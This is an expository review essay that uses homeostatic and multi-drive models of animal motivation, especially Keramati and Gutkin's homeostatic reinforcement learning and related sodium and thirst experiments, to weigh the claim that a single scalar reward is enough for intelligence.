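# Homeostatic and multi-drive models of animal motivation as evidence on scalar reward

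## The claim that animals maximize one reward, and the terms needed to test it

Animals stay alive by keeping bodily variables such as water, energy, salt and temperature within limits, a process called homeostasis. The level toward which the body pushes a variable is its set point, and the motivational pressure that a deviation produces, such as hunger or thirst, is a drive. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long asked how an animal with several drives settles on one action. AI researchers now face a similar question, and they disagree about whether a learning agent needs more than one measure of success. Both sides cite animals. One side holds that natural intelligence maximizes a single reward, and the other holds that animals serve several objectives that are never combined into one.

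### Reward, value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. It receives a reward of +1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies during a search and someone has to rescue it.

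Reward is the number that the learner is trained to maximize over time. Value is the total future reward that the learner expects from a state or an action. The action with the highest immediate reward may not have the highest value. Suppose the robot searches on a low battery, and half the time it collects two cans, while the other half its battery dies and it receives a reward of −3. The expected immediate reward is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5. Waiting might bring a fraction of a can, and recharging brings nothing. Recharging can still have the highest value, because it returns the robot to a high battery, from which it can search without risk. Sutton and Barto's *Introduction* to the same book likens rewards to pleasure and pain, and values to a more farsighted judgment of how good a situation is.

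A learner corrects its values by means of prediction error, the difference between what it received or newly expects and what it had expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value of the state the agent has left, V(s′) is the value of the state it has entered, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the robot expected 5 units of reward, receives 1 for picking up a can, and now expects 6 more. With γ = 1, the error is 1 + 6 − 5 = +2, and the robot raises its estimate for the earlier state. An error can occur without any reward. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), Richard Sutton gives the example of chess, where reward stays at zero until the game ends while the player's sense of winning or losing shifts with every move.

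The soda-can robot has a scalar reward, meaning one number at each moment. Its state could be a long list of sensor readings, but Sutton and Barto write that rewards "are always single numbers." A vector reward consists of several numbers, one for each objective, which stay separate during learning. A robot with a vector reward would keep separate estimates of future cans and future battery failures. In the scalar version, Sutton and Barto combined the two in advance by counting each rescue as a loss of three cans.

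### The squirrel, and the reply to it

Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Their main animal example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep hunger low, the squirrel has to recognize good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember where they are, and bluff about their location so that other animals do not steal them. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence would then all arise from one goal, with no need to posit a separate goal for each.

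The older reward hypothesis, which Sutton and Barto state in their textbook, holds only that maximizing the sum of a scalar signal can express any goal. Silver and colleagues add that pursuing one such goal in a rich enough world produces the abilities associated with intelligence.

Silver and colleagues specify a single number in their definitions, though not in the wording of the hypothesis itself. They define reward as "a special scalar observation" that arrives at every time step. They allow for several aims, since a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives," and they count multi-objective learning among the special cases that a solution to the general problem would cover. They do not insist that a real squirrel's reward is based on hunger, because they think survival time, avoidance of pain or reproductive success would produce much the same abilities. Sutton was more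 tentative in the AIhub interview. He said that people who want money, a house and good relationships really have one goal, and that the world forces trade-offs among the ways of reaching it. Asked in effect whether reward might have several dimensions, he answered "Maybe, but maybe not," and kept the single number as his null hypothesis.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied within months, and a journal published their paper in 2022. They accept that biological evolution optimizes one objective, reproductive fitness. The organisms that evolution has built are another matter: these have several objectives, Vamplew and colleagues argue, at every level of analysis from the chemical to the psychological. Their biological arguments are these:

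- Mammals have several innate goals, including relief of hunger, relief of thirst, social bonding and sexual contact, and no single one is primary.
- Reproduction is not itself among those innate goals, and comes about because animals pursue the others.
- Pain calls for a response at once while hunger can wait for hours or days, so one reward signal could not aggregate them.
- Even a single nutrient has several signals of its own, as when salt acts on taste receptors, on signals from digestion and on detectors of blood concentration.
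- People hold moral aims and life values that do not reduce to one another.
- Dopamine, the chemical messenger that people most often link with reward, conveys prediction error and not reward, and it drives learning in many domains.
- Oxytocin and serotonin also matter to pleasure, attachment and motivation, and neither could plausibly be a universal reward signal.
- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, may hold something like a common currency, but its exchange rates shift with hunger and thirst.
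- The brain as a whole uses three categories of dopamine signal, for basic goals, for the execution of movements and for supervised learning.

A weighted sum of food and water can fail to select the best option for an animal that needs both, whatever the weights. For example, one foraging site might offer 10 units of food and no water, a second 10 units of water and no food, and a third 4 units of each. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the sites score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third site, even though the animal would do best there. This counts against weighted sums more than against scalar reward in general, because a score equal to the smaller of the two quantities does select the third site. Strict priority is a harder case for scalar reward. If any gain in safety, however small, outranks any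 amount of food, and both vary continuously, no single number can represent the ordering.

Each side regards the other's case as the special one. In a later summary of their position, *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023), Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar is just a vector with one entry, whereas squeezing a vector into a scalar loses information. (They also object to scalar reward on grounds of safety.)

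### Four claims in one dispute

"Animals maximize one reward" can mean at least four things.

1. The description claim: an observer can describe the animal's behavior as the maximization of one quantity.
2. The training claim: one number at each moment trains the animal's learning system.
3. The common-scale claim: when the animal chooses, it compares unlike goods, such as food and water, on a single measure.
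4. The selection claim: evolution selects for one quantity.

The common-scale claim can be true of an animal even when the training claim is false. Suppose an animal has two learners, one trained by food and one by water. At a fork in the path, the food learner gives the left branch a value of 3 and the right branch 1, while the water learner gives them 0 and 4. The animal adds the values, gets 3 for left and 5 for right, and goes right. Its choices would not reveal that it has two learners, because as long as both predict the results of what the animal actually does, their values add up to exactly those of one learner trained on the summed reward.

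A second animal might follow a rule instead of adding, seeking water whenever its thirst passes a threshold and food otherwise. It has no common scale for comparing the two. The description claim still holds, at least in a weak sense, because an observer can invent a reward that gives one point each time the animal follows the rule. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behavior, but they say they mean something stronger. Selection for offspring could have produced either animal.

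Vamplew and colleagues therefore disagree with Silver and colleagues about less than the two papers' titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues accept the selection claim and dispute the training claim, and their point about shifting exchange rates bears on the common scale. Silver and colleagues mostly make a descriptive claim, about what "may be understood as" reward maximization. Sutton told AIhub that reward is enough to specify the problem, and that the paper does not deal with how to solve it. On that reading, facts about how a brain is wired do not count for or against the thesis. But Silver and colleagues also suggest that trial-and-error learning from an intrinsic reward may explain how a baby's brain becomes an adult's, and as an account of animals, that suggestion requires the training claim.

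### Why a reward that depends on hunger can still be a single number

A single scalar reward can depend on an animal's needs, so the fact that food is worth more to a hungry animal does not rule one out. In Sutton and Barto's formalism, the expected reward is a function of the state and the action, r(s, a), and the state may include the animal's internal state, the current levels of the bodily variables it regulates. For example, suppose a food pellet yields 5 when the animal is hungry and 1 when it is full, and a sip of water yields 4 when it is thirsty and 0 when it is not. The function takes hunger, thirst and the thing consumed as inputs and returns one number at each moment, so the reward is scalar. It would be a vector only if the learner received separate numbers for food and water and kept them separate. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory that defines reward as the reduction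 in drive caused by an outcome, uses scalar rewards of this kind.

Hunger is inside the animal's body, but it can still count as part of the environment, which supplies the agent's states and rewards. Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change at will as environment, and for an animal this includes muscles, sense organs and the machinery that computes reward. Silver and colleagues also place the body outside the agent. The decision-maker then receives hunger as an input, much as a robot's controller receives the battery level.

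The argument works only if the learner has access to that reading. If a learner could not sense its own hunger, the same lever would give it a reward of 5 on some days and 1 on others. It could learn only the average, so it would work as hard for food when full as when starving. Vamplew and colleagues also stress that a single number does not record which need an outcome served. A learner that has encountered salt only when it had plenty has learned that salt is worth little, and it may have to learn again when it runs short. Whether animals have this limitation is an empirical question.

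### What would count as evidence

For the description claim the conditions are known exactly. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a scalar reward that depends only on the latest step, together with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

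- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: its preference between A and B stays the same when each comes mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: placing the same experience t in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t) that depends on t alone.

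The first four conditions, which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, yield a utility u for whole histories. One could define reward as the change in that utility at each step, but computing it may require remembering the entire past. The fifth condition removes the need for this memory and gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t·h is the history h with t placed in front.

Whether temporal indifference holds can depend on what the state includes. Suppose an animal prefers to eat next, but after a salty meal it prefers to drink next. If the histories record only meals and drinks, the meal has reversed the animal's preference between the same two futures, and temporal indifference fails. If they also record thirst, there is no reversal, because drinking while thirsty and drinking while not thirsty are different experiences with different rewards.

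So an experimenter has to hold internal state fixed. Circular preferences within one state would count against the description claim, and so would the absence of any break-even gamble. Completeness is harder to test because an animal always does something, even if it cannot compare its options. One sign of incompleteness would be an animal that keeps wavering between two options after the experimenter slightly improves one, since an indifferent animal should then choose the improved option. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) identifies completeness as a real restriction because using a scalar reward rules out goals that cannot be compared. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) finds that for some combinations of task and environment, no reward that depends only on the latest step can express the task. To provide evidence for the claim, an observer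 should fix the reward first and then predict choices in new situations, because a good fit after the fact is not enough.

Testing the training claim requires evidence about learning. Suppose an animal expects food but receives water that it values equally. The prediction error is zero if the animal learns from one number, but if it learns from a separate number for each need, food falls below expectation and water exceeds it. Teaching signals that respond to such a swap, or that train values for only one need, would therefore count against the claim. A signal that has the same size and effects whichever need the outcome serves would support it. The number of bodily sensors is weak evidence of the number of rewards, because many sensors can contribute to one reward. An animal may also detect the swap because it keeps a model of which events follow which, as Silver and colleagues allow, so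 the experimenter must show that the signal changes values and not only knowledge.

Consistent exchange rates between rewards would support the common-scale claim. If an animal in a given internal state values one sip of juice as much as two pellets, and one pellet as much as three licks of salt, it should value a sip as much as six licks. Rates that depend on which pair the experimenter offers would count against the claim, as would a need that the animal won't leave unmet for any amount of anything else. The rates can change with hunger, provided they are consistent with one another at each level of hunger.

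The selection claim has to be tested across generations, because choices and brain recordings from one animal can't settle it. The test is whether a single measure of reproductive success predicts which variants spread, even when they meet one need better and another worse. If no single measure did, the claim would be false.

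## How homeostatic reinforcement learning turns bodily needs into one reward

The idea that an outcome rewards an animal by relieving a need is older than reinforcement learning. The psychologist Clark Hull set it out in *Principles of Behavior* (1943), and it dominated the psychology of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s. In Hull's drive-reduction theory, an animal learns to repeat whatever it did just before a drive, such as hunger, decreased.

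Several findings conflict with drive-reduction theory, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, try to revise the theory to account for them. Animals work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. Food injected into a vein relieves hunger, but animals do not find it rewarding, and the same is sometimes true of food delivered straight to the stomach. People work for money, and animals work for a light that predicts food, although neither the money nor the light reduces a drive. Animals also eat, drink and shiver before they have any deficit to correct.

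Keramati and Gutkin first stated their version in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011). In their model, reward is a reduction in Hull's drive, and the animal learns where and how to get it through reinforcement learning. This explains how both money and the light can become rewarding. Food that follows the light reduces the drive, prediction errors pass some of that value back to the light, and the animal will then work for the light.

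### One number from several deficits

In the theory, H is the animal's internal state and H* is the list of set points. The drive is one number that depends on all the deviations together:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

To compute it, raise each deviation to the power n, add the results and take the m-th root. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the drive before the outcome minus the drive after it:

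r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

An outcome that increases the drive has a negative reward and acts as a punishment.

Take n = 4 and m = 2, and suppose an animal lacks 3 units of food and 1 unit of water. Its drive is √(3⁴ + 1⁴) = √82, or about 9.06. One unit of food brings the drive down to √(2⁴ + 1⁴) = √17, about 4.12, so the food earns a reward of 4.93. One unit of water would bring it down only to √81 = 9, for a reward of 0.06. If the animal gets thirstier while its hunger stays the same, the rewards change as follows:

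| Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9.06 | 4.93 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 2 | 9.85 | 4.19 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 3 | 12.73 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 6 | 37.11 | 0.89 | 10.54 |

Thirst lowers the reward for food even when hunger is unchanged, because of the root. In every row, a unit of food removes 3⁴ − 2⁴ = 65 from the sum under the root, and the larger that sum already is, the less its square root changes. Without the root (m = 1), the reward for food would be 65 at every level of thirst. An animal could then compute a food reward from hunger alone and a water reward from thirst alone, and add them to get the total. When m is above 1, it needs to know both hunger and thirst to compute the reward for food.

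The curvature also solves the foraging problem that weighted sums cannot. An animal that lacks 10 units of food and 10 of water has a drive of about 141. Ten units of either one would reduce the drive by 41, while the mixed site, with 4 units of each, would reduce it by 91.

Setting m = n = 1 makes the drive the sum of the deviations, known as city-block distance. Keramati and Gutkin mistakenly call this a Euclidean distance, but the two match only when there is a single variable. For deficits of 3 and 4, the city-block distance is 7 and the Euclidean distance is 5. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the theory, correctly states that Euclidean distance requires m = n = 2. (The review swaps m and n, so its formulas look different from Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 formulas.) The slip matters here because the needs don't interact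 at all when m = n = 1.

The reward also depends on a less visible choice, the units used to measure each need. If water is measured in units half the size, food and water deficits of 3 and 1 become 3 and 2, and the drink that clears the whole water deficit earns 0.85 instead of 0.06, though nothing about the animal has changed. The formula has no term for the importance of each need, so the units determine how much each need counts. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier model, by Konidaris and Barto, that gave each drive a priority weight, with more weight on resources that were hard to reach. The paper's own model omits such weights because this makes theoretical results easier to obtain.

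So the theory assumes that an animal has a common scale for food and water, and does not explain how it comes to have one. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the scale might come from how rare each internal state is. They propose that the drive in a given state equals, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability of finding a member of the species in that state. A given fever and a given shortage of glucose would then produce equal drives if they were equally rare. But they choose the probabilities to fit their drive formula and do not measure how often animals are in each state.

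### Why maximizing this reward regulates the body

An agent that maximizes homeostatic reward over time also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can, provided that it discounts the future. The proof is short. Write D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at successive moments. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, once with a minus sign at the end of a step and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ at the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives

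D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because the agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, maximizing the discounted sum of rewards is the same as minimizing the discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, where the drive is zero. It also holds for paths that never end, as long as the drive stays bounded.

Suppose an animal starts with a drive of 4 and reaches its set point in two steps, with γ = 0.9. If the drive goes from 4 to 1 to 0, the rewards are 3 and 1, and their discounted sum is 3.9. If it goes from 4 to 3 to 0, the sum is 3.7. If it goes from 4 up to 10 and then to 0, the rewards are −6 and 10, and the sum is 3.0. The animal does best when it removes most of the drive early.

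Without discounting (γ = 1), all three paths score 4, because the intermediate drives cancel and leave only the first drive minus the last. A detour through severe starvation therefore doesn't lower the score if the animal recovers in the end. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal has to discount future rewards to stay stable.

One of the paper's reviewers, whose comments the journal published with Keramati and Gutkin's replies, thought this explanation of discounting solved a problem that only the formalism had created. The reviewer argued that an animal whose body reaches 45°C cannot come back to 37°C, so it could not take the detour that discounting is supposed to prevent. The reviewer thought it more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation and added simulations of an agent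 that starts 30 units from its set point without knowing which states are bad. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. The agent turns back because it has already been punished for moving away in nearby states, so it does not need to experience the extreme ones. But the simulation has no fatal limit. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units, so at least one would have died if the limit had been 50.

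Yoshida and colleagues point out that the homeostatic reward is related to reward shaping, a technique in which a designer adds rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. The relation makes it clearer why γ = 1 fails. If D is the drive before a step and D′ the drive after it, the reward D − D′ can be split like this:

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The term D − γD′ is a shaping reward, which can speed up learning but does not change which policy is best. The best policy therefore depends only on the other term, a penalty of (1 − γ)D′ for the drive that remains after each step. This penalty is zero when γ = 1.

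The proof doesn't depend on the exponents, the number of needs, or even on D being a measure of need. An agent that earns reward by reducing any bounded score will keep that score low. Another reviewer made the related point that the authors had assumed their result in defining drive. The equivalence does show that a single scalar reward is enough to regulate many variables at once, but it is not evidence that animals have such a reward.

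### What the exponents predict about behavior

Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which gives the drive a shape that implies four patterns an experimenter can look for in an animal below its set points. With n = 4 and m = 2, as before, the drive of an animal that lacks only food is the square of its food deficit.

- Dose: more food earns more reward. At a deficit of 3, one unit earns 5 and two units earn 8. When the number of lever presses per reward keeps rising, rats hold out longer for bigger rewards.
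- Deprivation: the same food earns more when the animal is hungrier. One unit earns 5 at a deficit of 3 and only 1 at a deficit of 1. Food-deprived rats also hold out longer on the rising schedule.
- Competing needs: a deficit of one kind lowers the reward for relieving another, as thirst does in the table. Keramati and Gutkin cite findings that calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus and that hunger inhibits sexual behavior.
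- Risk aversion: at a deficit of 3, a certain unit of food earns 5, while an even chance of two units or nothing earns 4 on average. In a simulation with two compartments that supplied the same average amount of food, the agent learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

Psychologists already knew of these patterns, and the authors chose the exponents to produce them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Only one of the four patterns, the competing-needs pattern, involves more than one need, and it has another possible explanation. Thirst might suppress eating because brain circuits for the two needs compete when the animal chooses, while the reward for food stays the same.

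Homeostatic reinforcement learning also does not explain why people often gamble to avoid a certain loss. Yoshida and colleagues describe the agents as loss-averse, in a way that is compatible with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. At a deficit of 3, losing a unit of food does give a reward of −7, while gaining one gives only +5. But the agent would accept a certain loss of one unit, with a reward of −7, over an even chance of losing two units or none, which averages −8. Keramati and Gutkin list different attitudes to risk for gains and losses among the things that their model does not yet explain.

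The reviewer who raised the problem of 45°C also doubted that the theory could be falsified and complained that its numbers came from tuning free parameters. The response to the review listed several predictions, including that the reward for food should rise and then fall as the portion grows. If an animal lacks one unit, a portion of one unit gives a reward of 1, two units give 0, and three give −3, because the larger portions take the animal past its set point. In older models that multiply a fixed reward by the level of deprivation, the reward rises linearly with portion size. The theory also predicts that an animal about to receive one outcome that reduces its deviation and another that increases it should take the helpful one first.

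In a third prediction, a lever delivers 1 gram of food per press for an hour, then 0.125 grams per press for the next hour. After the change, the simulated agent waits for its usual interval, presses, gets too little, and then presses in a burst until it is back at its set point. An agent that acts only when it falls below a threshold would go directly from one steady rate to another. These predictions can distinguish the theory from older models of appetite, but they can't show whether an animal has one reward or several, because an animal with separate rewards for hunger and thirst would behave the same way in each case.

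### Acting before there is a deficit

Hull's theory could not explain why animals respond to a need before it exists. Keramati and Gutkin's main example is a 1980 experiment in which Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The rats' temperature fell significantly on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in response to the cue, and this time there was no ethanol to cool them. After four days without ethanol the response had weakened, and the next injection cooled the rats more.

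A system that only corrects errors would not do this, because the rat's temperature is normal at the time of the cue. Warming up moves the rat away from its set point, but in homeostatic reinforcement learning it can still be the better choice. Suppose ethanol will cool the animal by 2 degrees for one step, and the learned response warms it by 1 degree beforehand. Let the drive be the square of the deviation, with γ = 0.9. If the animal does nothing, its drive stays at 0, rises to 4 and returns to 0, and the discounted rewards add up to −0.36. If it warms up, its drive rises to 1, stays at 1 and returns to 0, and the total is −0.19, because the animal takes a small punishment early and avoids a larger one later.

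In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent that received the cue could either start a warming response or do nothing, and ethanol followed an hour later. Averaged over 500 agents, the warming response became more frequent and the fall in temperature shrank. When the ethanol stopped, temperature overshot, as it had in the rats. The simulation shows that a learner with this reward would come to prefer the warming response, but not how a rat discovers it, since the agent could only choose between the right response and doing nothing.

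Keramati and Gutkin also predict that animals can learn arbitrary actions in advance of a need, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue announces cold. In the rival theory of predictive homeostasis, or allostasis, anticipatory responses are only reflexes. Another reviewer objected that incentive theories of motivation already describe how learned value drives behavior without a current deficit. Keramati and Gutkin answered that the best-known computational version of those theories multiplies a learned value by the current need. The rat doesn't need warmth before it receives the ethanol, so on their reading that version gives it no motive to warm up.

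### Taste as a forecast of nutrition

To deal with saccharin and with food that bypasses the mouth, Keramati and Gutkin separate what an outcome does to the body from what it tastes like. The animal uses taste and smell to form an estimate, K̂, of the true effect K, and its reward depends on the estimate:

r(H, K̂) = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The internal state itself still changes by K. An animal can therefore receive its reward at the first mouthful, long before digestion relieves the need.

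Their main evidence comes from experiments that McFarland published in 1969. Two groups of thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water by mouth. The green key was then disabled, and a new yellow key delivered water. One group still received the water by mouth, while the other received the same amount directly into the stomach through a tube. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The group that could drink switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more often, and then stopped as their thirst went away. The group with the tube never learned to use the yellow key, although it would have relieved their thirst, so what the animals learned to do depended on taste. When McFarland delivered water by both routes in different proportions, the point at which the animals stopped depended only on the total amount they received.

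The model reproduces both results. When half of each delivery arrives by mouth and half by tube, the agent learns to expect 0.5 units per peck instead of 1. It pecks more slowly and reaches its set point later, but takes in the same total. Keramati and Gutkin predict that real animals will also reach satiety faster when more of the water comes by mouth.

The simulation assumes that the estimate K̂ is zero for water delivered through the tube, and that alone guarantees that the agent won't learn to use the yellow key. A 2022 study by Grove and colleagues separated the effects of drinking from those of absorption and found that mice can learn to prefer fluids that rehydrate them better. Yoshida and colleagues cite this as support for a theory in which taste and bodily effect both matter. The finding fits better with an estimate that the animal revises after feeling the consequences than with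 one that stays at zero whenever water bypasses the mouth.

The theory can now explain why saccharin is rewarding: its sweetness leads the animal to overestimate how much it will reduce hunger. But reward no longer tracks the relief of a need, only a forecast of it, so maximizing reward is equivalent to regulating the body only if the forecast is unbiased. An animal that can get plenty of saccharin may maximize its reward and still go hungry.

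To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin also add a bonus T to the reward for food rich in fat, sugar or salt. The bonus doesn't depend on the animal's needs. When the drive is the square of the deviation, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the nutritional content of each portion. With T = 4 and K = 1, the animal eats as if its set point were 2 units higher. In their simulations, agents given this food settled above the true set point and ate more in total. The reward is still a scalar, but part of it doesn't come from reducing a drive. Because a bonus and a higher set point produce the same behavior, an observer who sees only how much an animal eats can't tell which one is the cause.

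### Bodies that run down, and the appetite for salt

Laurencon and colleagues found a different weakness in the original theory. If the internal state changes only when the agent acts, an agent that reaches its set point can stay there forever by doing nothing. In their version, time is continuous and the internal state also changes on its own as the body uses up resources. Reward is the rate at which the drive falls. The equivalence still holds, because the value of a state equals its current drive minus a positive constant, −ln γ, times the discounted total of future drive.

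They tested it on a simulated agent in a closed two-dimensional space with four fixed resources. The agent could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep, and it suffered from muscle fatigue and lack of sleep. It knew its drive function from the start but had to learn how its body worked and where the resources were. After training, when the agent lacked one resource, it expected lower future drive near that resource. This is a proof of concept in a world without chance events or other agents, and they warn that learning gets harder with more internal variables. Their algorithm also learns from the drive directly instead of from its reduction. Because the two are equivalent, either can be used, and in both cases the agent learns from a single number.

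The most direct comparisons between these models and animals concern salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* ranks sodium deficiency among the strongest homeostatic drives known in animals. Rats normally find a strong salt solution aversive, but they drink large amounts of it when low on sodium. Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, combined water and sodium in one drive, whereas earlier studies had simulated one need at a time. They compared their agents with published experiments on mice that could choose between plain water and saltwater. Agents that lacked sodium drank mostly saltwater, those that lacked water drank mostly water and some saltwater, and those that lacked both drank a lot of each. The mice had shown similar trends.

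Uchida and colleagues also simulated an experiment that tested the taste hypothesis. Some sodium-deprived mice received saltwater directly into the stomach before they could drink, while others had a strong salty taste in the mouth during the test. The infusion did not change how much salt the mice consumed, but the taste reduced it. The model gave the same result. Because the agent tasted salt whether it drank or not, doing nothing also seemed to relieve the need, and drinking lost its advantage.

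The paper acknowledges that the model's equal weighting of water and sodium may be wrong for real animals, and notes that the body seems to prioritize the overall concentration of its fluids over either one. It also acknowledges using Keramati and Gutkin's exponents without exploring alternatives. To match an experiment that silenced certain brainstem neurons, the model needed an added bias against drinking saltwater that affects the agent's choices but is not part of its reward.

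They also concede that their agent needs time to learn before its preferences switch, whereas animals that run short of salt can immediately become attracted to a cue they had learned to dislike. The agent needs this time because it computes its reward from its sodium level, but its learned values for drinking and not drinking do not take that level as an input. Keramati and Gutkin's theory allows the learner to use its internal state as an input, which would let it store different values for different levels of need, but it would still have to learn each one.

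In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) used sodium alone but let the agent learn its taste estimate from experience. They tuned the agents to match how little potassium salt sodium-deprived rats drink when sodium salt is also available. Then they offered the agents lithium salt, which rats without experience of it cannot tell from sodium by taste. The agents drank about equal amounts of sodium and lithium, as rats do, but this was a weak test because the two salts had been given the same taste estimate. Lithium did nothing for the deficit, so the agents came to value the shared taste at about half of what sodium was really worth. The model also predicts that sodium-deprived rats with access only to lithium will drink it at first and then stop.

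Duriez and colleagues tuned the model to drinking behavior, then compared its prediction errors with dopamine recordings they had not used for tuning. The prediction errors and dopamine signals both responded to sodium and lithium but not to potassium, and both shrank over ten infusions of salt. This is the right order for testing a theory of reward, but the groups of rats were small (five in the comparison across infusions), and the researchers scaled the model's responses to match the size of the recorded ones.

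In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues extend the framework to any drive function that is lowest at the set point and increases with distance from it. They explain how an agent may accept a larger deviation for a while to have a smaller one later, as when a body runs a fever to fight an infection. They also describe applications to robots and addiction, and consider whether money or social contact might have set points. Keramati and Gutkin had been more cautious on this last point, and described rewards with no known regulatory system, such as novelty and company, as a key challenge for the theory.

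Most of this evidence concerns one need at a time: thirst in McFarland's experiments, temperature in the ethanol study, and sodium in the work of Duriez and colleagues. Uchida and colleagues combined two needs, but they compared their model with the behavior of mice, not with a rival model that had separate rewards for water and sodium. The framework allows such a rival, and the review itself cites a version in which each need has its own learner. Keramati and Gutkin have shown that many drives can be combined in one scalar reward, and that an agent with this reward makes some of the same trade-offs as an animal. The theory assumes that the brain combines drives in this way, and these experiments do not test that assumption.

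## How the brain chooses between hunger, thirst and other needs

An animal cannot eat and drink at once, so when it is both hungry and thirsty, it must choose which need to meet first before it acts. Homeostatic reinforcement learning resolves this conflict in the reward by combining both deficits into one drive. Alternatively, the needs could remain separate until the animal chooses, then compete for control of its behavior.

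### Four ways to settle a conflict

Suppose an animal's hunger is 6 and its thirst is 5, with food and water both in reach. Its brain might compute the strength of its tendencies to eat and to drink, then act on the stronger. If each tendency is the need multiplied by the quality of the food or water, then poor food (0.5) and good water (0.9) give 3 for eating and 4.5 for drinking, so the animal drinks. This mechanism requires at least a crude common scale. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) distinguishes a ranking, which gives only the better option, from a currency, which also gives how much better it is. A ranking is enough to choose between one meal and one drink, but not to work out how much food a given amount of water is worth.

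One need may instead suppress another. The sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it meets, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but it doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, explains that egg laying releases a hormone that inhibits movement of the mouth. The slug doesn't compare the value of eggs as food with their value as offspring. By contrast, if hunger cells and thirst cells inhibit each other, the side with the stronger input wins, so the strength of the inputs works as a common scale even though no separate part of the brain compares them.

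A simpler rule is to rank needs in a fixed order. If thirst always comes first, the animal drinks until it is no longer thirsty and then eats, however hungry it is. This rule doesn't require comparing hunger and thirst on a common scale, because no amount of hunger changes the order.

The animal may also carry on with what it is doing and switch now and then. If it has a 1 in 20 chance of switching at every moment, it isn't comparing hunger with thirst. The same is true if thirst alone determines how likely it is to stop eating. It needs a common scale only if a certain rise in hunger can cancel the effect of a certain rise in thirst.

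### Does consistent choice require a common scale?

Many ethologists and neuroscientists have thought that the brain must compare competing needs. They argue that the body can do only one of several incompatible things at a time, so some process has to select among them. If that process is consistent, the same needs and opportunities lead to the same choice, and the choices fall into an order. They conclude that each tendency to act must have a strength that the brain can compare with the others. This "final common path" argument goes back at least to the physiologist Charles Sherrington and is named for the idea that many competing processes must act through the same muscles. Spurrett cites as an example a 1975 paper that David McFarland, whose drinking experiments featured in the case for homeostatic reinforcement learning, wrote with Richard Sibly.

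The last step does not follow, because an animal with fixed priorities is perfectly consistent without comparing anything. Spurrett distinguishes a currency that describes a pattern in choices from one that helps produce them, and he says only that the bottleneck makes a unified representation of value more likely.

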